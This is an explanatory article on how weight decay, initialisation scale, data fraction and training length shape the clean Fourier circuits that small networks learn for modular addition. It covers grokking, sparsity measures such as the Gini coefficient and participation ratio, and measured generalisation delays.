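# How weight decay, initialisation, data and training length shape the circuits small neural networks learn

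## What is a clean circuit, and which training settings are in question?

In machine learning, a circuit is the part of a neural network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. Nobody designs these circuits. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, people specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers in that field try to recover the computation from the weights after training. In small networks trained on simple arithmetic, they have sometimes recovered nearly all of it, down to the formula that individual neurons compute. Whether they can depends on the task and on how the training run was set up.

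A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A unit that computes one such sum is called a neuron. When the task has a fixed set of possible answers, the last layer produces a score for each, called a logit, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

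Training starts from random weights. The loss is a number that is small when the correct answer gets a much higher logit than the others. Each update changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate, η, sets the size of the change. Training loss is measured on the examples used for these updates, and test loss on examples held back from training. A network with low training loss and high test loss has memorised its training examples, and one with low loss on both has generalised.

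A circuit is clean if a short description captures it almost completely, leaving little in the weights unexplained. The opposite is a diffuse mechanism, a computation that is spread over many weights or components and has no known short description. A network can generalise even if its mechanism is diffuse.

### The four settings

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each update. Most of the experiments on small circuits use an optimiser called AdamW, whose update has two separate parts:

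θ ← θ − ηλθ

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here θ is a weight and λ is the strength of the decay. The second line is the learning step, where m̂ is a running average of the weight's gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight), v̂ is a running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The first line uses no data, so it pulls the weight towards zero whether or not the weight is useful. A weight stays large only if the learning step keeps pushing it away from zero.

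*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) separated weight decay from the gradient-based update. Common software had added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient by √v̂ along with the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrank less than others. Under AdamW, all weights shrink at the same rate.

λ does not always mean the same thing in different papers. In the original formula λ stands alone, so a value of 1 would erase the old weights at every update. PyTorch's widely used *AdamW* multiplies λ by the learning rate, as in the equations above. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, weight decay then multiplies the weights by 0.999 at each update. The decay time, 1/(ηλ), is the number of updates in which weight decay alone shrinks the weights by a factor of e, or about 2.7. In this example it is 1,000 updates. At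 the same learning rate, it would be 100,000 with PyTorch's default of λ = 0.01, and 10,000 with λ = 0.1, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as typical for language models.

The initialisation scale, α, is the size of the random starting weights relative to the usual default. It matters because the size of the weights is related to what they compute. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, plotted training and test loss against the overall size of the weights. The training curve was typically L-shaped and the test curve U-shaped, so a network with large weights can fit the training data and still have high test loss.

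The data fraction is the share of all possible inputs that the network sees in training. It is meaningful for an arithmetic table, which has a finite number of entries, but not for most real tasks, because nobody can list all possible photographs or sentences. Training length is the number of updates. Papers often measure it in epochs, or passes through the whole training set. If each update uses the whole training set ("full batch"), one epoch is one update.

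### Modular addition and grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock, and 8 + 5 modulo 12 is 1, the remainder when 13 is divided by 12. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 7 comes after 6. It is trained on part of the addition table and has to fill in the rest.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables like this. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, reads a sequence of symbols. Its attention heads move information between positions, and layers of neurons then process the result. In the paper's best-known run, the network was trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Its accuracy on that half was close to perfect in under 1,000 updates, but its accuracy on the other half barely improved until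 about 100,000 updates and came close to perfect only near one million. The paper named this grokking, meaning generalisation that arrives long after the network has fitted the training data.

Power and colleagues also varied the training settings, which gave the first hints of how those settings affect learning. For the task of composing permutations of five objects, when the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, reducing that share by one percentage point raised the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. Networks could also generalise without it, as in the million-update run above. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalised even when trained on 95% of the entries. When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of networks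 trained on modular addition, some plots showed the numbers arranged around a circle, whose function was then unknown. The circle was more visible in networks trained with weight decay.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked it out. Their recipe has become the standard one, and most later experiments are variations on it:

| Setting | Value |
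|---|---|
| Task | a + b modulo 113, which has 12,769 possible pairs |
| Network | transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons, without LayerNorm |
| Data fraction | 30%, or about 3,830 pairs |
| Optimiser | AdamW, full batch, learning rate 0.001 |
| Weight decay | λ = 1, for a decay time of 1,000 updates |
| Training length | 40,000 epochs, or 40 decay times |

Most transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. Leaving it out makes the network simpler to analyse. Over forty decay times, decay alone would shrink any starting weight to almost nothing, so any weights left at the end are there because the learning step kept rebuilding them. Networks trained this way fit the training pairs quickly and reach nearly 100% test accuracy after around 10,000 epochs.

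### The algorithm inside

The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For example, 50 + 80 modulo 113 is 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. On a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, moving 50 marks and then 80 more goes once around and ends 17 marks past the start. Rotation therefore gives the remainder directly, whereas ordinary arithmetic needs an extra step after the addition.

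The network uses several such circles at once, each with its own step length. On a circle of frequency k, adding 1 turns the position by k/113 of a full turn, an angle written w_k = 2πk/113. One of the frequencies in the main network was 14. On that circle, 50 lands at 700/113 turns, the same position as 22/113 of a turn, and 80 lands at 103/113 of a turn.

The computation has four steps.

1. The embedding, the first set of weights, turns each number into the coordinates of its point on the circle, a cosine and a sine. For frequency 14 these are (0.341, 0.940) for 50 and (0.849, −0.528) for 80.
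2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these coordinates together to get the coordinates of the sum, following the schoolbook identity cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and its counterpart for the sine. Here the cosine is 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528, or about 0.786, which is indeed the cosine of 12/113 of a turn, where 17 sits on this circle.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)). This is only a weighted sum of the two coordinates from step 2, so a single layer of weights can do it. The result is exactly 1 when c is the right answer and smaller otherwise.
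4. The network adds up these cosines over all its frequencies, and the total is the logit for c.

The last step is needed because one circle doesn't clearly separate the correct answer, 17, from every wrong one. On the circle of frequency 14, the wrong answer 25 is almost on top of 17 and scores 0.998. On the circle of frequency 35, the two are on nearly opposite sides, and 25 scores −0.990. The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, their scores would add up to 5 for 17 but partly cancel for wrong answers, giving about 1.4 for 25 and about 2.6 for 33, another near miss.

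Periodic patterns in the weights were the first clue that the network does this, but a pattern in the weights may not affect the output. Nanda and colleagues then checked the individual parts. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula (a quadratic in sines and cosines at a single frequency) explained more than 85% of the neuron's variation across inputs. The sum of five cosines from step 4 explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

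The removal experiments are even more convincing because they test what the network depends on. Deleting any one of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the parts of the network outside the description were, on balance, slightly harmful noise. Both of these losses are tiny, and accuracy is perfect either way. In a separate test, removing the ten directions that the output weights read from the neurons' activations (a sine and a cosine for each frequency) raised the loss to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers the same score. The description is about as close to a complete account of a trained network as anyone had produced at the time, though 79 neurons fall short of the 85% mark and the other 5% of the logit variance is unaccounted for.

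Four more runs from different random starts learned the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies each, but which frequencies they used varied by chance. Some other architectures solve the task with a different algorithm.

### Measuring how clean a circuit is

Researchers use a few metrics to measure how clean a circuit is. Two of them measure sparsity, which is how much a few entries in a list of numbers dominate the rest. Researchers compute both on the weights after a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves and records the strength of each frequency.

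The Gini coefficient is the measure economists use for inequality of wealth. For N non-negative values sorted from smallest to largest, c₁ to c_N, with total C, Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, write it as

G = 1 − 2 Σ (cₖ / C) · (N − k + ½) / N

The Gini coefficient, G, is 0 when all values are equal and approaches 1 when one value accounts for the whole total. If five of the 56 possible frequencies modulo 113 had equal strength and the others had none, G would be 1 − 5/56, or about 0.91. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six desirable criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met all six.

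Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, brought in a different measure from physics, the inverse participation ratio. For a list of Fourier components u it is

IPR = Σu⁴ / (Σu²)²

If m components are equally strong and the rest are zero, the ratio is 1/m, so its inverse roughly counts the components that take part. Gromov's networks are simpler than transformers, with just two layers of weights, and he wrote down an exact formula for weights that solve modular addition. In that formula, every neuron is a pure wave with a ratio of 1. Trained networks have lower ratios. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), the average was 0.43 for networks that grokked and 0.53 for networks that learned the task steadily, with no delay. The late jump in accuracy evidently does not make the weights periodic.

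The two measures can disagree about the same network, because researchers usually compute the participation ratio neuron by neuron and the Gini coefficient over a whole weight matrix. Gromov's formula uses every available frequency but gives each neuron only one. Each neuron is therefore perfectly sparse, but across the whole network the frequencies are about equally strong, so the Gini coefficient would be near zero. In the trained networks of *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026), too, most neurons had one dominant frequency, and these frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48. Nanda's transformers, with three to five frequencies, are sparse by both measures.

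The remaining measures show how much of the behaviour the description covers. Variance explained is the share of the variation in a quantity, such as the logits, that a proposed formula reproduces. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the terms for a + b at the key frequencies. If it is low, those frequencies are sufficient. Excluded loss is the loss on the training data after deleting only the key frequencies. This deletion has little effect on a memorising circuit, which is spread over all frequencies. A low excluded loss therefore means that the network can still get its training answers from memory, and a high one means that it relies on the Fourier algorithm. Nanda and colleagues tracked both losses during training and used them to divide the run into phases of memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup.

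### Generalising, sparse and readable

Several experiments show that a network can get a perfect test score without having found the neat algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, instead of weight decay. The ones that generalised had test accuracies between about 99.6% and 100%, but the Gini coefficient of their embeddings was only 0.19 to 0.26, against 0.55 to 0.80 for the networks trained with weight decay. Most of the dropout networks also used more frequencies, up to nine. The researchers suspect that dropout forces a network to keep redundant copies, and that these runs may also have been too short. In one odd case with weight decay, a network trained on 80% of the pairs had a test loss below one millionth, but the cosine formula explained only 64% of the variance in its logits. This was a single run, and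 the method for picking out key frequencies may have missed one.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of an addition table after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without any weight decay or dropout, the networks learned the wrong labels and still scored close to 100% on the test pairs. The networks contained two groups of neurons, one with high participation ratios and one with low. When the researchers deleted the low-ratio neurons first, the network lost the wrong labels and kept its test accuracy. Deleting the high-ratio neurons first did the opposite. So one network can contain both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and test accuracy reveals only the generalising one.

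Periodic weights do not guarantee generalisation either. *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?* (Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising while its embeddings stayed periodic. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that, early in ordinary grokking runs, training on an incomplete table similarly produces a distorted version of the Fourier solution that overfits the training pairs.

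Readability is a separate property, because it depends partly on the reader. Every sparsity measure above depends on a choice of basis, the set of building blocks used to describe the weights. The same weights can be sparse in one basis and dense in another. Nanda and colleagues found that an ℓ1 penalty, which favours setting many weights to exactly zero, never led to grokking. They suggest that the penalty pushes the network to use few neurons, which makes it harder for the network to use few frequencies.

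Modular multiplication is a clear case. Modulo a prime, every nonzero number is a power of some fixed number g, so multiplying numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7 with g = 3, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, and their product is 3⁵, which is 5. For a network that receives its numbers as arbitrary symbols, this task is the same as modular addition with the labels shuffled, as Power and colleagues had already noted. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) confirms that trained networks solve multiplication in the same way as addition, with weights that are periodic only after the numbers are reordered by exponent. Someone who took the Fourier transform in the usual order, 1, 2, 3 and so on, would not see these clean waves and might well conclude that the mechanism was diffuse, even though the circuit would be just as sparse.

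Computing restricted and excluded loss requires even more knowledge, because the key frequencies have to be found by analysing the trained network. A high score on any of these measures is therefore good evidence of a clean circuit, but a low score can mean either that the mechanism is diffuse or that nobody has yet found the basis in which it is simple. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their progress measures are specific to small networks on one task.

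## How does weight decay turn a memorising network into a sparse circuit?

The standard run on addition modulo 113 lasts 40,000 epochs, but the network settles on its final method within the first 14,000. Training and test losses barely change for most of that time, so Nanda and colleagues used two measures that do change, restricted loss and excluded loss, to reconstruct how the network developed.

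### The three phases of the main run

| | Memorisation | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 0 to 1,400 | 1,400 to 9,400 | 9,400 to 14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | flat | low |
| Test loss | high | high and flat | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss (key frequencies only) | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss (key frequencies deleted) | falls | rises | levels off |
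| Gini coefficient | almost flat | rises slowly | rises sharply |

In the first phase, excluded loss falls along with training loss, as expected of a network that is memorising. Restricted loss stays high because the key frequencies are still useless on their own.

Over the next 8,000 epochs, the network gradually switches from memorisation to the Fourier algorithm on the pairs it has already learned. The ordinary loss curves hardly change during this time, but excluded loss rises, restricted loss falls, and the sum of the squared weights shrinks smoothly.

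By epoch 9,400 the generalising circuit is in place, but the network still fails on unseen pairs because the memorising circuit adds large logits for wrong answers. Nanda and colleagues checked this by measuring accuracy throughout training with only the key frequencies kept, and found that this reduced network generalised long before the full one did. During cleanup the memorising weights disappear, the sum of squared weights drops steeply, and the Gini coefficient and test accuracy rise sharply. The rise in test accuracy therefore marks the removal of the memorising circuit, thousands of epochs after the generalising circuit began to form.

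The key frequencies are identified from the finished network, so the researchers also tried a version that doesn't require knowing them. They computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the largest loss. The curves looked broadly similar.

The networks from all five random starts finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times. In the main run, circuit formation took eight decay times and cleanup took between four and five. If weight decay drives these changes, they should be this slow, and excluded loss never rose in a run without weight decay.

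### Why the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one

Once a network answers every training example correctly, it isn't obvious why it should keep changing. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) gives the example of a model with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is 1 + 1 = 2, so the perfect solutions are all the points on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2. Training that starts from (−1, 1) gets close to (0, 2) in about ten steps. That solution doesn't add correctly in general. For example, it gives 2 for 3 + 1.

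The loss is zero everywhere along the line, so its gradient cannot move the weights from one solution to another. Weight decay moves them by reducing the sum of their squares, which is 4 at (0, 2) and 2 at (1, 1). Over a few hundred steps the weights reach (1, 1), which is ordinary addition.

Musat proved that larger networks behave in the same way under certain conditions. Close to the set of perfect solutions, the gradient of the loss pushes the weights almost straight back towards the set, while weight decay moves them along it in the direction that shrinks them fastest. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved a similar result for more general losses. The network first fits the training data quickly, then drifts slowly towards smaller weights. Both proofs assume infinitely small steps and a weight decay close to zero. Musat's also assumes a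 squared-error loss, which can reach exactly zero, unlike the cross-entropy loss in the main run. Musat then trained small two-layer networks on modular addition, and their updates matched the predicted direction best during the delayed rise in generalisation.

These results explain why the weights keep shrinking, but not why smaller weights should mean better answers on unseen pairs. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a reason. They write the quantity that training minimises as

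L = L_CE + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights. L_CE is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the training examples, with p the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. (For plain gradient descent this penalty is equivalent to weight decay. For AdamW it is an approximation.)

When every training answer is already correct, multiplying all the logits by a number above 1 always lowers the cross-entropy. With 113 possible answers, a correct logit 10 above each of the others gives a loss of about 0.005, and one 20 above gives about 0.0000002. But larger logits need larger weights, which increase the weight penalty. Training settles where increasing the weights further would add as much to the penalty as it removes from the cross-entropy.

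Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. To compare two circuits, we scale them until they produce the same average logit, then measure the norm P of each, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The circuit with the lower P is more efficient. If a network contains both, gradient descent keeps increasing the more efficient circuit's contribution to the logits and decreasing the other's, because each small shift reduces the weight decay penalty without changing the training logits.

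Grokking then requires both a memorising circuit and a generalising one that is more efficient but slower to learn. The network ends up relying on the generalising circuit because it is more efficient, but generalisation is delayed because that circuit takes longer to learn.

Varma and colleagues built a minimal simulation to show that these ingredients are enough. Two fixed lookup tables stood in for the circuits. Both gave correct answers on the training examples, but on the test examples one gave correct answers and the other gave wrong answers with high confidence. Gradient descent could change only the strength of each table. Each strength was the product of two numbers, so that it would grow slowly if one of them started out tiny. That number started at 0.005 for the generalising table and at 1 for the memorising one. The generalising table had a norm of 1 and the memorising table a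 norm of 2, which favoured the generalising table.

The simulation grokked with these values. The generalising table stayed weak until about step 2,500, then displaced the other table, and the total norm fell. Raising the generalising table's norm to 4 removed its efficiency advantage, and the table never grew. Giving both tables the same starting values removed the delay, so test loss fell together with training loss. The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but it cannot show that real networks work this way, because its circuits are ready-made and a real network has to build them.

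Measurements on real networks support the assumption about efficiency. Varma and colleagues trained some transformers on random labels, which they could only memorise, and others on so much data that nearly all of their logits came from the Fourier algorithm. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the number of training pairs grew, while the generalising networks needed the same weights regardless. (Memorising can therefore be the cheaper option when the dataset is very small.)

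They also followed the two circuits through one ordinary run with nearly the same recipe as the main run:

- By step 200 training accuracy was perfect and the weight norm had reached its peak.
- Up to step 1,500 the logits from both circuits grew even as the norm fell, and the generalising circuit overtook the memorising one.
- Test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000.

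In this run, too, the generalising circuit was stronger than the memorising one long before this was visible in the test loss. But the measurement is rough. Nobody knows the algorithm behind the memorising circuit, so the researchers counted everything outside the Fourier terms as memorisation, which tends to make the generalising circuit look better than it is.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why networks learn the generalising circuit more slowly than the memorising one, and that it relies on weight decay although grokking sometimes happens without it. The account also does not explain why the generalising circuit should be sparse.

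### How a squared penalty produces sparsity

A squared penalty can spread a computation evenly across weights instead of making it sparse. In Musat's example, it moved the weights from (0, 2), which uses only one weight, to (1, 1), which uses both equally. But when a signal has to pass through several layers, the penalty favours sparsity, because the weights along the signal's path multiply.

Take a path through two layers with weights a and b. Its contribution to the output is c = ab, and its penalty (leaving out the factor λ) is ½(a² + b²). Because (|a| − |b|)² can't be negative,

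½(a² + b²) ≥ |ab| = |c|

The two sides are equal when a and b have the same size, so the cheapest way to build the path costs |c|. For three layers, with c = abd, the inequality between the arithmetic and the geometric mean gives

½(a² + b² + d²) ≥ (3/2) |c|^(2/3)

The minimum again requires equal weights. Now suppose a network's paths must contribute 8 in total. One path can supply all of it, or eight paths can supply 1 each.

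| Layers in the path | Least cost of a path (c positive) | One path of 8 | Eight paths of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c²/2 | 32 | 4 |
| 2 | c | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | (3/2)c^(2/3) | 6 | 12 |

With one layer, spreading the computation across several paths reduces the weight decay penalty to an eighth of what it would be with a single path. With two layers, the penalty is the same either way. With three, using a single path halves the penalty.

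Two layers can still produce sparsity if the paths aren't equally useful. Suppose each unit of path A contributes 1 to the output and each unit of path B only 0.9. In a single layer, the penalty for an output of 8 is smallest when the network uses both almost equally, with 4.4 units of A and 4.0 of B. In two layers, the penalty is proportional to the total number of units, so it is smallest when the network uses A alone, which needs the fewest units.

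Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025) proved the general version in *Deep Weight Factorization*. They replaced every weight of a network with a product of D factors and applied the squared penalty to the factors. This gives the same minima as penalising the sum of |c|^(2/D) over the weights c of the original network. For D = 2 this is the ℓ1 penalty, and for larger D it penalises small weights more heavily still. Varma and colleagues derived the same exponent differently. In their model, the penalty leaves only the most efficient circuit if circuits have at least two layers, but every circuit keeps some of the total strength if they have fewer than two "layers". Their simulation used 1.2 "layers", for which the best solution still gives the memorising table one-ninth of the total strength.

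The argument also suggests why the starting weights matter. Suppose a three-layer path has weights all equal to a, and the loss falls by g for each extra unit of output. The loss gradient pushes each weight up by g·a², because the effect of one weight is proportional to the product of the other two. Weight decay pulls it down by λ·a, so the path grows only if g·a is greater than λ. With g = 1 and λ = 0.2, a path whose weights are 0.5 grows and one whose weights are 0.1 shrinks towards zero, although both would be equally useful at full size. As the growing path produces more of the needed output, g falls for all the others, and more of them drop below the threshold.

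All of this rests on several assumptions:

- Each path has its own weights. In a real network many paths run through the same weight, so the costs do not simply add up.
- The weights along a path are balanced, as they are at any minimum.
- Training gets to a minimum. In one of the experiments by Kolb and colleagues, a small network with D = 4 generalised just as well with a low learning rate as with a high one, but only the high rate made it sparse (99.4% of the weights were gone).
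- The penalty acts as it would under plain gradient descent, which is only approximately true of AdamW.

The main run shows some indirect evidence of balancing. Two of the four attention heads mostly amplify the signal from the embedding. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small, so that the network brings the signal to the necessary size by multiplying across layers.

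The kind of sparsity that weight decay favours also depends on what counts as a path. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (2023) applies the two-layer argument to neurons that replace negative values with zero. The penalty on a neuron's input and output weights reduces to the product of their lengths, which favours networks with few active neurons. The transformer in the main run, however, uses most of its 512 neurons and is sparse in frequencies. This is compatible with the derivation because rotating the coordinates doesn't change a sum of squares, and a suitably scaled Fourier transform is a rotation. Weight decay therefore penalises a wave that runs through all 113 entries of a weight list exactly as much as a single Fourier coefficient of the same length. An ℓ1 penalty on the individual weights depends on the coordinates and is much larger for the wave, which fits the finding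 that this penalty never led to grokking.

### Competition between frequencies inside a neuron

If the path argument is right, small initial differences decide which parts survive. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the February 2026 paper from Yale University, examines this by following every neuron in a small network. The modulus is 23, so there are 529 input pairs and 11 frequencies. The network has 512 neurons and no separate embedding. Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number. It adds the weights for its two inputs, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and passes the result on through 23 output weights.

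Any list of 23 weights is the sum of a constant and 11 waves, each with a magnitude and a phase (how far along its cycle it starts). At random initialisation, every neuron's weights contain all 11 waves. After training on the complete table, each neuron has essentially one frequency, shared by its input and output weights, and the output phase is twice the input phase.

The doubling follows from the trigonometry. If the activation function squares its input, a neuron with frequency w and input phase φ produces a term cos(w(a+b) + 2φ). Multiplying it by an output wave with phase ψ gives, among other terms, cos(w(a+b−c) + 2φ − ψ), which peaks at the right answer only when ψ = 2φ. Calling the misalignment D = 2φ − ψ, the input magnitude r and the output magnitude s, the paper derives how they change early in training, with p as the modulus:

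dr/dt ≈ 2p · r · s · cos D

ds/dt ≈ p · r² · cos D

Each frequency follows its own pair of equations and is unaffected by the other ten. Larger magnitudes mean faster growth, so an early lead widens. A misalignment of 60 degrees halves the initial growth rate, and one above 90 degrees makes the wave shrink at first. Meanwhile the misalignment, D, moves towards zero, faster when the magnitudes are large. The frequency that starts with the best combination of large magnitude and small misalignment wins. The researchers prove that if all magnitudes are equal, the best-aligned frequency wins with high probability. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights determine which frequency wins.

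These equations do not include weight decay. On a complete table, the gradient of the loss alone leaves each neuron with one dominant frequency. The derivation assumes very small starting weights and the squared activation, but experiments with the usual activation gave nearly the same result, with weak components at multiples of the dominant frequency.

Weight decay plays a role when part of the table is missing from the training data. In the grokking experiment, the researchers trained the network on 75% of the pairs with λ = 2. By about step 2,200 it had memorised the training pairs, and each neuron already had a leading frequency, with a good deal of noise at the others. Test accuracy was about 70%, but only because a + b equals b + a, so the network could answer a test pair if the reversed pair was in the training set. It failed completely on pairs that were missing from the training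 set in both orders.

Over the next several thousand steps, the leading frequency in each neuron kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. After about step 10,000, the training loss was so low that its gradient had little effect. Weight decay then dominated, and the last errors disappeared slowly.

In the main run, on Nanda's transformer, the weights shrank throughout circuit formation. In the smaller network they kept growing until around step 10,000, by which time test accuracy was already close to 100%, so a falling weight norm is not a reliable sign that a clean circuit is forming. In both runs, weight decay removes the parts that contribute least to the training answers. For the smaller network, the evidence for this is the timing of the changes, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a matching run at λ = 0.

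The explanation based on two competing circuits also fits the smaller network less well, because that network memorised the training pairs with a distorted Fourier solution and then generalised by removing the distortion.

### One frequency per neuron or few in the whole network

Pruning within each of the 512 neurons left it with a single frequency, but together the neurons still used all 11.

The network benefits from keeping all the frequencies because each neuron's output contains unwanted terms besides the useful cosine, and these cancel only when many neurons with different phases and frequencies are added together. When everything that can cancel has done so, the output is highest at the correct answer, with two false peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the correct answer is 14 and the false peaks are at 10 and 18. The researchers also built networks directly from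 their formula, always with 128 neurons of the same strength, and varied the number of frequencies. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four, 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight and below 10⁻¹⁴ with all 11. More frequencies gave a lower loss for the same amount of weight, so weight decay did not push the network to eliminate any.

Nanda's transformers kept only three to five of their 56 frequencies. Networks trained on a related task are also selective. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to compose the 120 permutations of five objects. In these networks, representations play the role of frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices composes the permutations. Six representations are useful for this task, and the main network relied on two. As a result, its embeddings used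 only 17 of 120 possible independent directions. The two representations explained about 85% of the variance in the logits, and deleting the remainder did not change the loss. Which representations a network learned, and how many, varied with its random initialisation.

The embedding is a likely explanation for the difference. In the networks of Nanda and of Chughtai, all neurons share the same embeddings. A new frequency requires a new pair of waves in the embedding, but any number of neurons can then use that pair without increasing the squared penalty on the embedding. Weight decay therefore favours reusing frequencies. In the modulus-23 network, each neuron has its own input weights, so reusing a frequency does not reduce the penalty. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments also differ in modulus, data fraction and λ.

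Weight decay also doesn't reduce the number of frequencies to one, because a single frequency barely separates the right answer from its nearest rival. With one frequency, a lead of 10 in the logits would require multiplying the cosine by about 6,500. With the five frequencies of the main network, equally weighted, a factor of about 4 on each cosine is enough. A handful of frequencies keeps the weight decay penalty low because it avoids both the large weights that one frequency would need and the extra embedding waves that 56 would need.

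## How long must training last, and how strong may weight decay be?

Weight decay shrinks weights at a known rate, so λ and the learning rate should give a rough forecast of how long a network needs to generalise. Under decay alone, each update multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ. After s updates, a weight norm that started at w₀ has fallen to about

w₀ · exp(−ηλs)

If the network generalises once the norm reaches some critical value w_c, the wait is

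s = ln(w₀ / w_c) / (ηλ)

The logarithm is the number of decay times needed. Halving the norm takes 0.69 decay times, and dividing it by ten takes 2.3. Doubling λ halves the total time, while doubling the starting weights adds only 0.69 decay times.

Networks trained with the standard recipe of Nanda and colleagues generalise about ten decay times into a run of forty. By then, decay alone would have divided the weights by 22,000, and the network would give almost the same score to all 113 answers. The learning step keeps rebuilding the weights, so the actual wait can be much longer than the minimum given by the formula.

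### Measured waits

Manir and Rupa (2026) report measurements that can be used to check this in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*. They trained networks on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 and recorded the typical (root mean square) size of a weight. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has layers of neurons but no attention, it fell from 0.209 at the start to 0.0225 when the network generalised. Decay alone would have shrunk the weights that much in 2.2 decay times, but the network took about 8. In a transformer with λ = 1, decay alone would have needed 1.6 decay times, but the network took about 60.

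The formula does better on proportions. Manir and Rupa varied λ with three random starts per value and at most 400,000 updates per run. The last column converts their delays into decay times. (The MLP's optimiser uses momentum, which carries most of each update over into the next. Here it makes the effective learning rate ten times the nominal one, and the conversion allows for that.)

| Network | λ | Runs that generalised | Mean delay after fitting, in updates | Delay in decay times |
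|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, gradient descent | 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | more than 1 |
| | 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 5.8 |
| | 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 6.6 |
| | 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,300 | 6.8 |
| | 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,300 | 7.6 |
| | 0.002 and 0.005 | 0 of 3 each | never fitted the training pairs | |
| Transformer, AdamW | 0.01 | 0 of 3 | none within 400,000 | about 4 or more |
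| | 0.1 | 3 of 3 | 202,700 | 20 |
| | 0.5 | 3 of 3 | 35,300 | 18 |
| | 1 | 3 of 3 | 44,000 | 44 |
| | 2 | 3 of 3 | 65,300 | 131 |
| | 5 | 3 of 3 | 24,000 | 120 |

The MLP needs six to eight decay times over a twentyfold range of λ. At that rate, the networks with λ = 0.00001 would have needed about two million updates, so they may have failed only because the runs were too short. The transformer run at λ = 0.01 may also have been too short, since it lasted four decay times and the next two settings needed about twenty. The lower end of a "useful range" of λ therefore depends at least partly on how long the experimenter trains the networks.

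For the transformer, the proportionality breaks down above λ = 0.5. Manir and Rupa call λ = 5 the best value based on these three runs. When they repeated the λ = 5 run with five random starts, the mean delay was 50,800 updates, the same as for five starts at λ = 1. Chance strongly affects such comparisons. Of five two-layer MLPs with identical settings, three generalised by update 34,000, one generalised at update 212,000, and one had not generalised by update 400,000.

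Nanda and colleagues tried λ = 0.3 and λ = 3 alongside their usual λ = 1. They state in both the text and the caption to their loss curves that weaker decay slowed grokking, but the epoch counts in the text, 3,000 for λ = 0.3 and 20,000 for λ = 3, show the opposite. The two numbers were probably swapped. If so, the networks took about 6 decay times to grok at λ = 0.3, 5 to 10 at λ = 1 and 9 at λ = 3, which would fit the proportionality well.

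### Is the falling norm what the network waits for?

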